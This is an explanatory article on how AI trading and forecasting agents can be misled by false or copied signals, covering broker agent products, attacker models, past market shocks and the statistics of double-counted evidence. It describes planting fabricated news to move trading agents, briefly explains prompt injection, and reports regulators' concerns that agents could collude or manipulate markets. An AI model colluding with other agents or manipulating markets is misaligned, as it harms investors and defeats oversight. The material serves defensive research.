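# Manipulation resistance when many AI agents aggregate each other's signals

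## How AI agents come to rely on one another's signals

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that reads information and then decides or acts. Some agents trade shares, while others forecast events or prepare research for people and other agents. A signal is anything an agent treats as evidence, such as a headline, a share price or another agent's report. Because many agents read the same sources, and some read one another's output, a single false signal can reach an agent by several routes and look like independent confirmation. Research on manipulation resistance examines how far an attacker can mislead such systems and which designs make that harder. It draws on statistics, computer security and the economics of markets, where versions of the problem existed long before language models.

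*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent by a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out with a tool, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next plan. The agent takes in outside signals when it observes and produces signals for others when it acts, because its order moves a price and another agent may read its summary.

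### Three channels

Text is the widest channel. An agent may subscribe to a news feed, or it may search the web or an archive and pass the results to the model, a step called retrieval. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes a typical trading agent. Each trading day it receives prices and volumes, along with text from news, social media, company fundamentals and sometimes analysts, and it returns an order to buy, sell or hold. In the paper's account, nobody checks the text for accuracy before the agent receives it.

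Agents can also pick up signals from prices. A price reflects what other traders have bought and sold, so an agent that sees a share fall sharply may infer that somebody knows something. An agent can also use prices in one market to decide what to trade in another. *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading* (Inskip, 2026) reports that the broker Public lets its agents watch the odds on Kalshi, an exchange for contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and use those odds to trigger trades elsewhere in a customer's portfolio.

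Agents also rely on reports from other agents. Within one company, an analyst agent may summarize the day's news for a trading agent that never sees the articles. Reid and colleagues expect more of these reports to pass between companies, and some agents already deal with unknown counterparties on the open internet. An agent that gets a stranger's report online often has only the report, so it can't check what the report was based on, as a company could if it ran every agent in the chain.

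Signals in one channel influence signals in the others. A rumour leads some agents to sell, and the price falls. The fall then becomes news. Inskip describes AI summaries at the brokers Interactive Brokers and Robinhood that explain to customers why a share has moved. Another agent reads the summary, looks at the price and writes a report that cites both. An agent at the end of this chain sees a post, a price and a report that all derive from one rumour, their evidence root.

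Robinhood (2026) announced add-on data services for its customers' agents. One tracks emerging stories in social media chatter about thousands of US stocks. Another identifies key price levels and mispriced options. A third, Market Interpreter, combines options data, price levels, sentiment and company fundamentals into one reading and explains it. If a customer subscribes to all of them, the agent receives what look like separate opinions, but the services may share inputs, and the agent may have no way to check.

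### Where agents already trade and forecast

Trading by agents became a retail product in the course of 2026. Of the 14 brokers that Inskip reviews, seven run their own connection for outside AI agents, and all seven launched it that year. The connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents call tools that other companies publish. Interactive Brokers (2026) at first admitted only tools from the certified marketplaces for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and in July opened its accounts to a much wider range of MCP software. Robinhood reported in September that over 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents since May, and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. (A tool use can be no more than a look at a price, so this is not a count of trades.)

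Robinhood also announced agents inside its own app, intended for its roughly 29 million customers, though the rollout was still incomplete when Inskip wrote in November. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the customer chose among three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. A very large number of agents may therefore run on very few models. In such a monoculture, agents tend to make the same mistake at the same time.

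Brokers differ in how much a person sees before an order goes out. At Interactive Brokers, the agent by default only drafts an instruction, which the customer then submits. Since October, customers who have approved at least ten AI-drafted trades over two weeks can let the agent submit orders on its own from a separate pot of cash. Public's agents run unattended once the customer has approved a strategy. Robinhood turns trade approvals on by default for its built-in agents and off for external ones. Its customers also accept a disclosure, in Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, that the company does not supervise, monitor or audit the third-party agents they connect. When approvals are off, an agent may therefore trade on information that neither the broker nor the customer has looked at.

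Forecasting systems depend on text even more heavily. A typical one turns a question ("Will the central bank cut rates in March?") into search queries, retrieves news articles, prompts a model for a probability and often averages several such answers. The forecasting website Metaculus has run a quarterly tournament for AI forecasting bots since 2024. The benchmark *ForecastBench* scores AI systems on questions about future events. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) examines how a fake news article affects the forecasts of systems of this kind.

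Professional trading firms have moved more slowly. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden (2026) said that for now they mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. The professional traders in St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026) expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. Regulators are worried nonetheless. In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee looked at what happens when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). These warnings concern a market that does not yet exist at full scale, and they are not evidence that AI agents have already caused a crash.

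### Aggregators and their attackers

An aggregator is the rule, model or market that combines many signals into one belief or decision. Examples include the median of twenty forecasts, a language model that reads ten headlines and issues one order, and a market, whose price combines the trades of everyone in it. Manipulation resistance is how little a given attacker can move the aggregator's output with given resources. Any claim of resistance has to specify both the attacker and the resources, because a median of twenty forecasts barely moves if one forecaster lies, but a liar who controls eleven of them can set it to any value. Resistance is not worth having by itself, since an aggregator that ignores every signal is perfectly resistant but useless.

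The weakest attackers can only publish text, which costs almost nothing. Wang and Saxena assume an attacker who has a public account on a platform such as X but no money to trade with, no knowledge of the agent's model or instructions, and no access to a major news agency's feed. An attacker who takes over a trusted outlet is in a much stronger position, as a false tweet from the Associated Press's hijacked account showed in 2013.

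An attacker with capital can influence prices directly by trading. This is expensive because better-informed traders can profit from the mispricing, but it may still be profitable if enough investors follow the price. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen.

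An attacker may also be able to add identities. In a Sybil attack, one operator poses as many participants. This works best where each participant has an equal say, and its difficulty depends on how hard or expensive it is to open more accounts. Finally, an attacker may control an agent inside the system. Computer scientists call such an agent Byzantine, meaning that it can send any message, including different lies to different agents. *TradeTrap*, one of the earlier studies that Wang and Saxena review, tampered with a trading system's own components, including its ledger and the execution of its orders. Real attackers can combine these powers, and a defence against one may not work against another. For example, a fee for opening accounts deters Sybil attacks but does not stop someone from telling a plausible lie through a single account.

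False evidence also differs from prompt injection, the better-known attack on language models. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a command in a web page to disregard its owner's orders. False evidence contains no command, only a claim about the world, such as a report that a chief executive has been arrested. An agent whose job is to trade on news is doing its job when it trades on that report. Wang and Saxena conclude that no filter that looks only at content can distinguish a fabricated report from a genuine breaking story of the same form. They think only provenance, a record of where the item came from, or the agent's own view of the market can be used to tell them apart. Their point is strongest in the first minutes of a story, before other outlets have had time to confirm or deny it.

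Signals can match without anyone having planned it. Newspapers reprint a wire story in good faith, and a thousand agents on the same model may summarise it in much the same words. Roberts raises the possibility that trading agents might coordinate by conferring and moving together into or out of an asset. Breeden is concerned that agents could respond alike to the same triggers without communicating at all. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, listed both herd-like behaviour and self-learning algorithms that manipulate markets as dangers. Whether matching signals were planned matters to a regulator looking for someone to punish, but much less to the agent that reads them, since honest copies inflate its confidence exactly as planted ones do.

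### One report counted three times

Suppose an agent holds shares in a company and wants to know whether the company is about to lose its largest customer. It starts at even odds, 1 to 1. A post appears that says yes. Posts of this kind are twice as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false, and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, multiplies the odds by that ratio:

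1/1 × 2 = 2/1, a probability of 2/3, or 67%.

Now the share price dips, because other agents have read the post and sold. A research agent then writes a note that the customer may be leaving, on the strength of the post and the dip. If the first agent treats post, price and note as three independent reports, each as strong as the post, it multiplies three times:

1/1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8/1, a probability of 8/9, or 89%.

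The correct probability is still 67%. Once the post is out, the dip and the note would have followed whether or not the claim was true, so each should multiply the odds by 1. The agent has three reports, but their effective number, the number of independent reports that would carry as much information, is one. If the agent is instructed to sell at 80% confidence, it sells without enough evidence. An attacker who wrote the post has moved the agent's confidence by 39 percentage points instead of 17 with one post.

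An agent can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss independent evidence as a copy. If the price had dipped because a supplier's employees were selling on what they had seen themselves, the dip would have been real confirmation, and discarding it would have been too cautious. Most cases lie between pure copying and full independence, and statistical theory treats them formally.

### Attack success rate, Brier score and calibration

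For agents that make decisions, researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which false information changes the decision. Wang and Saxena record what their agent does with honest input, then add one false text, run the agent ten times and count the runs in which its action or the number of shares differs. They count any change, even one the attacker did not want, so an agent that still buys but buys fewer shares adds as much to the rate as one that switches from buying to selling. An agent that never reacts to news also scores zero, the best possible result. Wang and Saxena therefore want anyone who proposes a defence to report its results at a fixed false-positive rate, meaning a set limit on how often the defence rejects genuine news.

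Forecasting systems state probabilities, which are commonly measured by the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80% of the events it puts at 80% happen.

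The agent that counted one report three times does badly on both. Suppose it meets many claims like the one above, each with an honest report of the same strength. It states 89% and is right 67% of the time. Its Brier score averages 2/3 × (1/9)² + 1/3 × (8/9)², about 0.27, compared with 0.22 for an agent that counted the report once and 0.25 for one that never read it. Under these assumptions, counting an honest report three times is worse than ignoring it, even when there is no attacker.

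However, a good Brier score does not prove resistance to manipulation, because the score is an average and one badly manipulated forecast among a thousand hardly changes it.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Recorded market events show whether false or misread signals have moved real prices. Investigators cannot rerun history without the false signal, so they have to infer how much of a fall it caused, and the older cases involve trading programs much simpler than today's agents. Mathematical theory shows what must follow from its assumptions, as with the 8 to 1 above, but cannot settle whether actual agents count reports that way. Controlled experiments can, because a researcher can give the same agent the same input with and without a false report and compare the decisions. But the setting is artificial, usually with no market reacting and no company issuing a denial,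 and the models tested soon go out of date.

In field experiments on prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events, researchers place trades in live markets and watch whether other traders undo the effect. The results hold for those markets and traders, and extend to markets full of AI agents only by analogy. Simulations can include hundreds of AI agents, with prices that respond to their orders. Their results depend on how the researchers built the agents and the market, so simulations are better for comparing designs than for predicting how often a crash will happen. The Bank of England's simulation work with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements aims to make such comparisons. Breeden said it is meant to find out which aspects of an agent's design could drive herding.

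## Recorded market shocks from false or misread signals

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour, though nobody had published any false news. The US futures and securities regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in a joint report. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes that report at length and also analyses every account that traded in the market where the crash began.

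At 2:32 pm in New York, with prices already volatile and buyers scarce, a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. (The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies.) The company used a program that sold at a pace equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High volume usually means that a large order can go through without moving the price much. That afternoon, however, the fast trading firms that bought the contracts soon resold them, often to one another. Volume rose although few lasting buyers had arrived, so the program sold faster.

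It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, far more than the intermediaries were willing to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net holdings of the fast traders and the slower market makers never exceeded 6,000 contracts. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. According to a letter in the SEC's files, the price then fell 12.75 points, a little over 1%, in about half a second. The last 6 of those points took five milliseconds, as stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, triggered further selling.

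At that moment, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's Stop Logic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through until an auction set a new opening price. Buyers returned and the futures began to recover, but many individual shares and funds kept falling, partly because stop orders to sell them met hardly any buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 pm, most prices were back to normal.

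The misread signal was trading volume. The figures were accurate, but the program treated them as a sign of willing buyers when part of the volume came from traders reselling contracts it had sold. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the fast traders traded in the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before it. Testing any one of their programs alone might therefore have revealed nothing wrong.

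### The hacked Associated Press account, 2013

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), one of the world's largest news agencies. At 1:07 pm, the account falsely reported that explosions at the White House had injured the president, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). The account had nearly 2 million followers, according to Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*, and the false report made the S&P 500 plunge for about three minutes.

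The usual figure for the fall is $136.5 billion. According to International Business Times, Reuters calculated it by applying the index's 0.93% drop to a total value of about $14.6 trillion. This was a paper loss at the lowest point. Only people who sold near the bottom lost money permanently, and those who bought from them gained it.

The AP disclosed the breach within ten minutes, and White House spokesman Jay Carney told reporters that the president was fine. Prices had already recovered by the time Twitter suspended the account, after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets. The lie was easy to check. Many other journalists would have reported real explosions at the White House almost at once, so the fact that no other news agency reported any was strong evidence against the message. The retweets only repeated the original claim and added no evidence for it.

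It is much less clear who or what sold. According to a news release by Gambini (2015), *With One False Tweet, Computer-Based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic*, observers attributed the fall to algorithms "based on its speed". Two days after the event, Gandel (2013) was still asking in *Tweet Retreat* whether machines that read the news had caused it. (Gandel also notes that Jamais Cascio, of the think tank Institute for the Future, had predicted such a crash less than a year earlier, with Twitter bots spreading a story planted by hackers.) The SEC looked into the matter, but Commissioner Daniel Gallagher could not yet say what the facts were, according to Daily Maverick (2013).

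The speed of the fall is weak evidence that programs read the text, because three minutes is long enough for a person to read one sentence and sell. Even if programs did most of the selling, they may have reacted to the falling price instead of the text, as programs had in 2010. The two explanations call for different defences, since better checks on news would stop a program that reads headlines but not one that follows prices.

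### The false picture of the Pentagon, 2023

On 22 May 2023, soon after the US market opened, a picture that appeared to show smoke near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. It was probably made with AI. The claim resembled the one from 2013, but it did not come from a trusted news agency's account. According to Dogwood, a Virginia news site, those who passed it on included RT, a Russian state broadcaster with more than 3 million followers, and a verified account that falsely appeared to belong to Bloomberg News. Investment websites popular with day traders also repeated it.

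Just past 10 am, the S&P 500 was down about 0.3%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). The Pentagon's protection agency and the local fire department then jointly denied the blast in a statement quoted by Michigan Public (2023). By 10:11 am the index was back above the previous day's close, according to Anadolu Agency's *Fake image of Pentagon blast sparks US stock market panic* (2023).

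The Los Angeles Times called this possibly the first time an AI-generated image had moved the market. The fact-checking site Snopes said only that the picture "may have" caused the dip. That is the safer reading, because the S&P 500 moves by 0.3% on most trading days and a fall of that size could have happened without the picture. Reports also differ on the size of the fall. Anadolu gives 0.15%, and Snopes cites a drop of 0.26% in the four minutes after one prominent post.

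### The tariff headline of 7 April 2025

The largest of these shocks by far was a rise in US share prices on Monday, 7 April 2025. Shares had been falling for days because of new import tariffs, and most were down another 2% to 4% that morning (Axios, *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report*, 2025). Then a rumour spread that President Trump might suspend most of the tariffs for 90 days. The S&P 500 gained $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18 am, according to Dow Jones figures in a report carried by GBH (2025). The Journal puts the rise at nearly 6%.

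The fact-check *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied* (Czopek, 2025) and the newsletter The Donut (2025) include enough timestamps to trace the rumour from one outlet to the next.

| New York time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 8:30 | On Fox News, White House adviser Kevin Hassett answers a question about a 90-day pause by saying that the president will decide | Czopek |
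| 10:09 | Share prices begin to climb | Czopek |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an X account with about 700 followers, posts that Hassett has said Trump is considering a pause | Czopek |
| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an anonymous X account with 850,000 followers, posts the same claim | Czopek |
| 10:14 | The website ForexLive warns that the source is unclear | Czopek |
| 10:14 | Presenters on the business channel CNBC mention the claim as unconfirmed | The Donut |
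| 10:18 | CNBC shows the claim in an on-screen banner without a source | The Donut |
| 10:20 | Reuters sends out the claim, citing CNBC | The Donut |
| 10:26 | CNBC says on air that the report was wrong | The Donut |
| 10:33 | A CNBC correspondent reports the White House press secretary's denial | Czopek |
| 10:41 | The S&P 500 has lost the entire gain | The Donut |

People took the market's rise as confirmation of the headline and also used the headline to explain the rise. Czopek recounts that the owner of the Walter Bloomberg account told *The Wall Street Journal* that the market's movement was a reason to think the claim credible. CNBC's presenters brought up the rumour to explain a sudden rally.

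An agent that checked several channels at 10:20 would have found two posts on X, a television banner, a Reuters story and a price jump, and could easily have counted them as five confirmations. As far as anyone knows, all five came from one headline by an unknown author, which distorted an interview in which Hassett had confirmed nothing. The agent could still have discovered the problem in time. ForexLive had published its warning six minutes earlier. Reuters cited CNBC, and CNBC's banner cited nobody, so an agent that followed the citations back would have found in two steps that the claim had no named source.

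Prices started to climb about two minutes before the first known public post. Hammer Capital later said that trading desks had begun circulating the headline at 10:09 and that it had only repeated what the market was reacting to. If so, the rumour began in private messages. Alternatively, the first buyers may have had some other reason to buy, and the headline then spread during a rally already under way. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* repeats *The Wall Street Journal*'s statement that the headlines set off high-frequency trading, but this is hard to check without account records like those for 2010.

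Two days later, on 9 April, Trump did announce a 90-day pause of some tariffs for all countries except China. The 7 April report was still false, because Hassett had not said what it claimed. But scoring forecasts only by their outcomes would have rewarded an agent for believing it. A test of manipulation resistance therefore has to record separately whether a source is reliable and whether its claim comes true.

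### A fictional scenario, February 2026

In February 2026, shares fell after a little-known firm called Citrini Research published a scenario of about 7,000 words on Sunday the 22nd. It was written as if in June 2028, when AI has displaced so many office workers that US unemployment is above 10% and the stock market has dropped 38%. The text was not forged, and the firm explicitly labelled it a scenario and not a prediction. Lichtenberg (2026), in *People are getting fake news on their phones*, says that the story still risked becoming fact as it spread across investors' phones.

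The S&P 500 fell more than 1% on Monday and the Dow Jones fell 1.7% (Oninvest, *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties*, 2026). The Dow closed at its lowest point of the day (DePorre, 2026), so it did not rebound within minutes as markets had in the earlier cases. Many companies named in the scenario fell much further than the Dow. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) lists the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler, which each lost more than 9%.

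Commentators disagree about how much of the selling Citrini caused. DePorre calls the scenario the primary reason. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests more cautiously that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Oninvest mentions two other causes: uncertainty over which tariffs would stay, and new features in Anthropic's coding tool, after which IBM's shares fell 13%. The Edge Singapore calls that IBM's worst plunge in 25 years, but traces the start of the day's selling to Citrini. The heavy losses among the companies Citrini named are the best evidence that the scenario mattered, but they are ambiguous evidence because software companies were also the obvious ones to sell on any bad news about AI competition.

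It is also unclear whether the sellers made a mistake. The scenario could have been written whether or not a crisis was coming, so its appearance alone should barely change anyone's forecast. Investors might still have learned something new from its argument. Lichtenberg reports that the economist Tyler Cowen and the *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong thought the argument poor. Both objected that if AI produces a flood of goods, somebody has to earn and spend enough to buy them. But an investor who agreed with both could still have sold sensibly on Monday morning because others were likely to sell.

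No official could end the episode with a denial, because Citrini had not claimed that anything had happened. A fact-checking filter would have let the text through for the same reason. An agent needs to know that the text is hypothetical, but another agent can leave that out when summarizing it.

### Which of these shocks a trading halt could have stopped

Exchanges and regulators responded to the Flash Crash with circuit breakers, rules that stop trading automatically when prices move too far. In May 2010, the chair of the SEC described new limits on how far a single share's price could move before trading in it paused. A more refined version, Limit Up-Limit Down, followed in 2013. It prohibits trades outside a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5% in either direction for most of the day. If the price stays at the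 edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

Regulators also tightened the rules for market-wide trading halts. All US share trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, unless the session is almost over. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

The crash of 6 May 2010 prompted these rules. At its low that day, the S&P 500 was more than 8% below the previous close, so the 7% rule would probably have halted trading. The bands would have prevented the trades at prices 60% away from prevailing prices.

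Market-wide halts and price bands on single shares would have done little about the other four shocks. The falls of 2013, 2023 and 2026 were all far smaller than the 7% that triggers a market-wide halt. The 2025 move was upward, and market-wide halts apply only to falls. The price bands work in both directions, but a steady move can avoid triggering them because they are set around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. A share that rises 6% over ten minutes at an even pace is never more than about 1.5% above that average. IBM could lose 13% in a day without a pause for the same reason.

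A halt might not have helped in 2025 even if one had applied. A five-minute pause starting at 10:13, when the Walter Bloomberg account posted, would have ended at 10:18, as the claim went up on CNBC's screen. Traders would have come back to more copies of the rumour and still no denial. A five-second pause was enough for the E-mini in 2010 because the market lacked only buyers, who could return at once. After a false report, a pause helps only if someone finds out the truth before it ends, which in 2025 took between 15 and 22 minutes from the first post.

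### The missing comparison

All five events involved real money and traders reacting at market speed, which is difficult to reproduce in a laboratory test of trading agents. Nobody can rerun the events without the signal, but timing gives some evidence of whether the signal caused the price move. In 2013, a sharp fall began with the message and reversed within minutes, and it is hard to think of another cause that fits. A day-long decline, like the one in February 2026, could have many other causes.

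Market conditions also affect the size of a shock. Axios read the April 2025 swing as a sign of how desperate people were for tariff relief. The same headline might have moved prices much less in a calm week, so the $2.4 trillion figure is little help in predicting the effect of the next false report.

There is even less evidence about automation. Regulators investigating the Flash Crash had a record of every E-mini trade and the accounts on both sides, but Kirilenko and colleagues still had to infer from trading patterns which accounts belonged to fast traders. For the later events, the public evidence is mostly impressions of speed and remarks by market participants. None of it identifies an AI agent built on a language model as a cause. Web articles such as BlockEden.xyz's *The February Wick* (2026) and CallSphere's *AI Agents Cause First Major Financial Trading Incident* describe crashes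 caused by swarms of AI agents in February and March 2026, but no official record of either event was found.

Officials still discuss such a crash as a possibility. The OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, reports that in June the Bank was researching "kill switches" for AI agents. The entry refers to harm that could plausibly occur, not harm that has occurred. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that in November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

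The recorded events are also unrepresentative, because they became famous for moving prices. False reports that traders ignored left no mark on price charts, and without a count of them, nobody can work out from market history how often false reports succeed.

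## The theory of copied evidence and its test on language models

The agent in the opening example counted a post, a price and a note as three reports, and on 7 April 2025 an agent could have counted five. Statisticians have studied this kind of double counting for decades, mostly with human experts in mind. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, applies this work to AI agents. Reports now take very little effort to produce. A system can send one document to thirty agents, get back thirty reports in different words, and treat them as thirty pieces of evidence.

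### Reports that add nothing

Let Θ stand for the fact an agent wants to know, such as whether a company will lose its largest customer. R stands for the reports the agent has already taken into account, and Z for one more report. Bara calls Z an epistemic Sybil if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0.

The left side is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much, on average, learning Z reduces uncertainty about Θ for an agent who already knows R. If it is zero, learning Z should not change the agent's probability. The term "epistemic Sybil" comes from the Sybil attack, but an epistemic Sybil needs neither an attacker nor a false identity. For example, a newspaper that honestly reprints a wire story produces an epistemic Sybil for every reader who has already seen the story.

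A translation, a summary and a ten-page analysis of the same press release can all be epistemic Sybils, because the definition doesn't refer to wording. Two identical sentences can both add information if two people wrote them after separate observations. Whether a text is an epistemic Sybil also depends on the reader, since a reprint is new information to an agent that missed the original.

Language models make it harder to say what counts as a pure copy. A model that paraphrases a report may correct it using what it learned in training, which adds information that the original lacked.

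Now suppose that a set of reports, Y, comes entirely from one piece of evidence, E. The world influences the evidence and the evidence influences the reports, with no other path between them. Then

I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E).

The reports together cannot contain more information about the world than the evidence they are based on. Bara calls this the no-minting principle. It follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory that processing a signal cannot add information about what caused it. A second report on the same document can still be useful, because one reader may catch a figure that another missed.

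This limit weakens a well-known argument for trusting majorities. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if each juror is right more often than not and the jurors err independently, a large enough jury is almost certain to reach the right verdict. Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, assume instead that the jurors all base their votes on one body of evidence. They prove that as the jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. (Their example of misleading evidence is an innocent person's hair that the wind has blown to the scene of the crime.)

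Suppose the evidence points the right way in 80% of cases and each juror reads it correctly 70% of the time. A single juror is right with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, where the second term covers jurors who misread misleading evidence and are right by accident. If 101 jurors with that accuracy erred independently, their majority would be right about 99% of the time. Because they share the same evidence, their majority is right only 80% of the time, and adding jurors does not help.

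### Why no rule can work from the reports alone

An agent could avoid double counting if it could recognize copies. Bara uses a small example to prove that no rule can reliably recognize them from the reports alone.

Take a yes-or-no question at even odds and two reports, each from a source that is right 70% of the time. Both say yes. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability of yes is 0.70. If the reporters worked independently, both say yes with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 when the answer is yes, and with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 when it is no. The probability of yes is then

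0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.845.

An aggregator that receives only the two reports has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which is wrong in at least one of them. The best compromise, about 0.772, is off by 0.072 in each case. Picking an answer at random cannot bring the average error below 0.072 in both cases at once. The gap between the two correct answers grows with the number of reports. Five agreeing reports justify 0.70 if four are copies of the first, and about 0.986 if all five are independent.

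The proof allows a rule that is right on average. If an agent knew that half of all such pairs were copies, the correct response to two agreeing reports would be about 0.753, and giving it would make the agent well calibrated over many pairs. But the rule works only while the share of copies stays the same, and an attacker can raise that share by publishing copies.

An agent that cannot find out how its sources are related could also choose the strategy with the best guaranteed result, whatever the correlation between the sources. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) studies this approach. In its example, a patient has either Covid or flu, with equal probability. A treatment is worth 30 to a Covid patient and −20 to a flu patient. Coughs occur in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases, so treating everyone who coughs yields 8.5 per patient on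 average. Deciding by fever alone yields 6.5. Nobody knows how often the two symptoms occur together, and the paper proves that without this knowledge, no strategy combining them can guarantee more than 8.5.

For any choice between two actions when the world can be in only two states, the safest strategy is to follow the best single source and ignore the rest. An agent that must either sell or hold based on a yes-or-no question would therefore use one source. Copies would not affect its decision, but neither would independent confirmation, and an attacker who took control of that source would control the decision.

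### The effective number of reports

Most reports fall somewhere between pure copies and independent observations. Suppose a document states a quantity with some error, and m agents read it, each adding an error of its own. If the document's error has variance (average squared size) σ² and each reading error has variance ν², one report has variance σ² + ν². Averaging the m reports shrinks the reading errors but not the document's error, which is the same in every report, so the average has variance σ² + ν²/m.

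The average of k independent reports, each with its own document, would have variance (σ² + ν²)/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reports that would be exactly as accurate:

k = (σ² + ν²) / (σ² + ν²/m).

Now let ρ be the share of a report's variance that comes from the document, σ²/(σ² + ν²). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by σ² + ν² gives

k = 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m) = m / (1 + ρ(m − 1)).

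This is the effective number of reports. When ρ = 0, all m reports count in full, and when ρ = 1, they are verbatim copies and count as one. For ρ between 0 and 1, k rises with m but never exceeds 1/ρ.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) credits the formula to Clemen and Winkler. Survey statisticians have long used the same correction for groups of similar respondents. The formula is exact when errors are normally distributed and every pair of reports is equally correlated, but it is an approximation for yes-or-no reports. Shao and colleagues calculated the exact worth of three agreeing reports from one source, each 65% reliable. At a correlation of 0.3, they are worth 1.70 independent reports, while the formula gives 1.88. At 0.6, they are worth 1.27, while the formula gives 1.36.

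The derivation assumes that each agent misreads the document in its own way. Agents on the same model may well misread it in the same way. Write γ for the correlation between their reading errors. The shared part of the variance then grows from σ² to σ² + γν², and ρ becomes

ρ = (σ² + γν²) / (σ² + ν²).

Bara measured these quantities for a small language model that read short business memos, and found σ² = 2,519, ν² = 5,108 and γ = 0.719. Shared reading errors raise ρ from 0.33 to about 0.81. The formula then gives these effective numbers.

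| Reports from one document | Effective number, reading errors independent (ρ = 0.33) | Effective number, reading errors shared (ρ = 0.81) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 32 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 3.0 | 1.2 |

For this model, the first two or three readings of a memo provide almost all the information that repeated reading can, so the other 29 agents cost money and add almost nothing.

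Using different models adds less independent evidence than the number of models suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel of nine language models that classified 1,000 items. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for panels of AI judges in general. Researchers have also measured correlated errors among AI traders in prediction markets.

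### Thirty-two readings of one memo

To see what miscounting does, Bara ran more than 20,000 model calls on memos about fictional companies. Each memo gave the quarterly revenue of three business segments: one as a plain figure, one as a percentage of the first, and one as growth over the previous quarter. The model had to work out the total, which the memo never stated. The memo's figures implied a total somewhat different from the company's true revenue, so an estimate could be wrong because the memo was wrong or because the model made an arithmetic mistake.

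The companies had to be fictional so that the model could not know their revenue from training. As a check, the model also guessed revenue from each company's name alone, and these guesses correlated only weakly with the true figures (0.165).

Two aggregators then combined the model's estimates. The naive one treated every report as independent. The provenance-aware one took into account which reports came from the same memo and applied the formula with ρ = 0.33. Each gave a best estimate and a 95% interval, which should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. Coverage is the share of intervals that do contain it.

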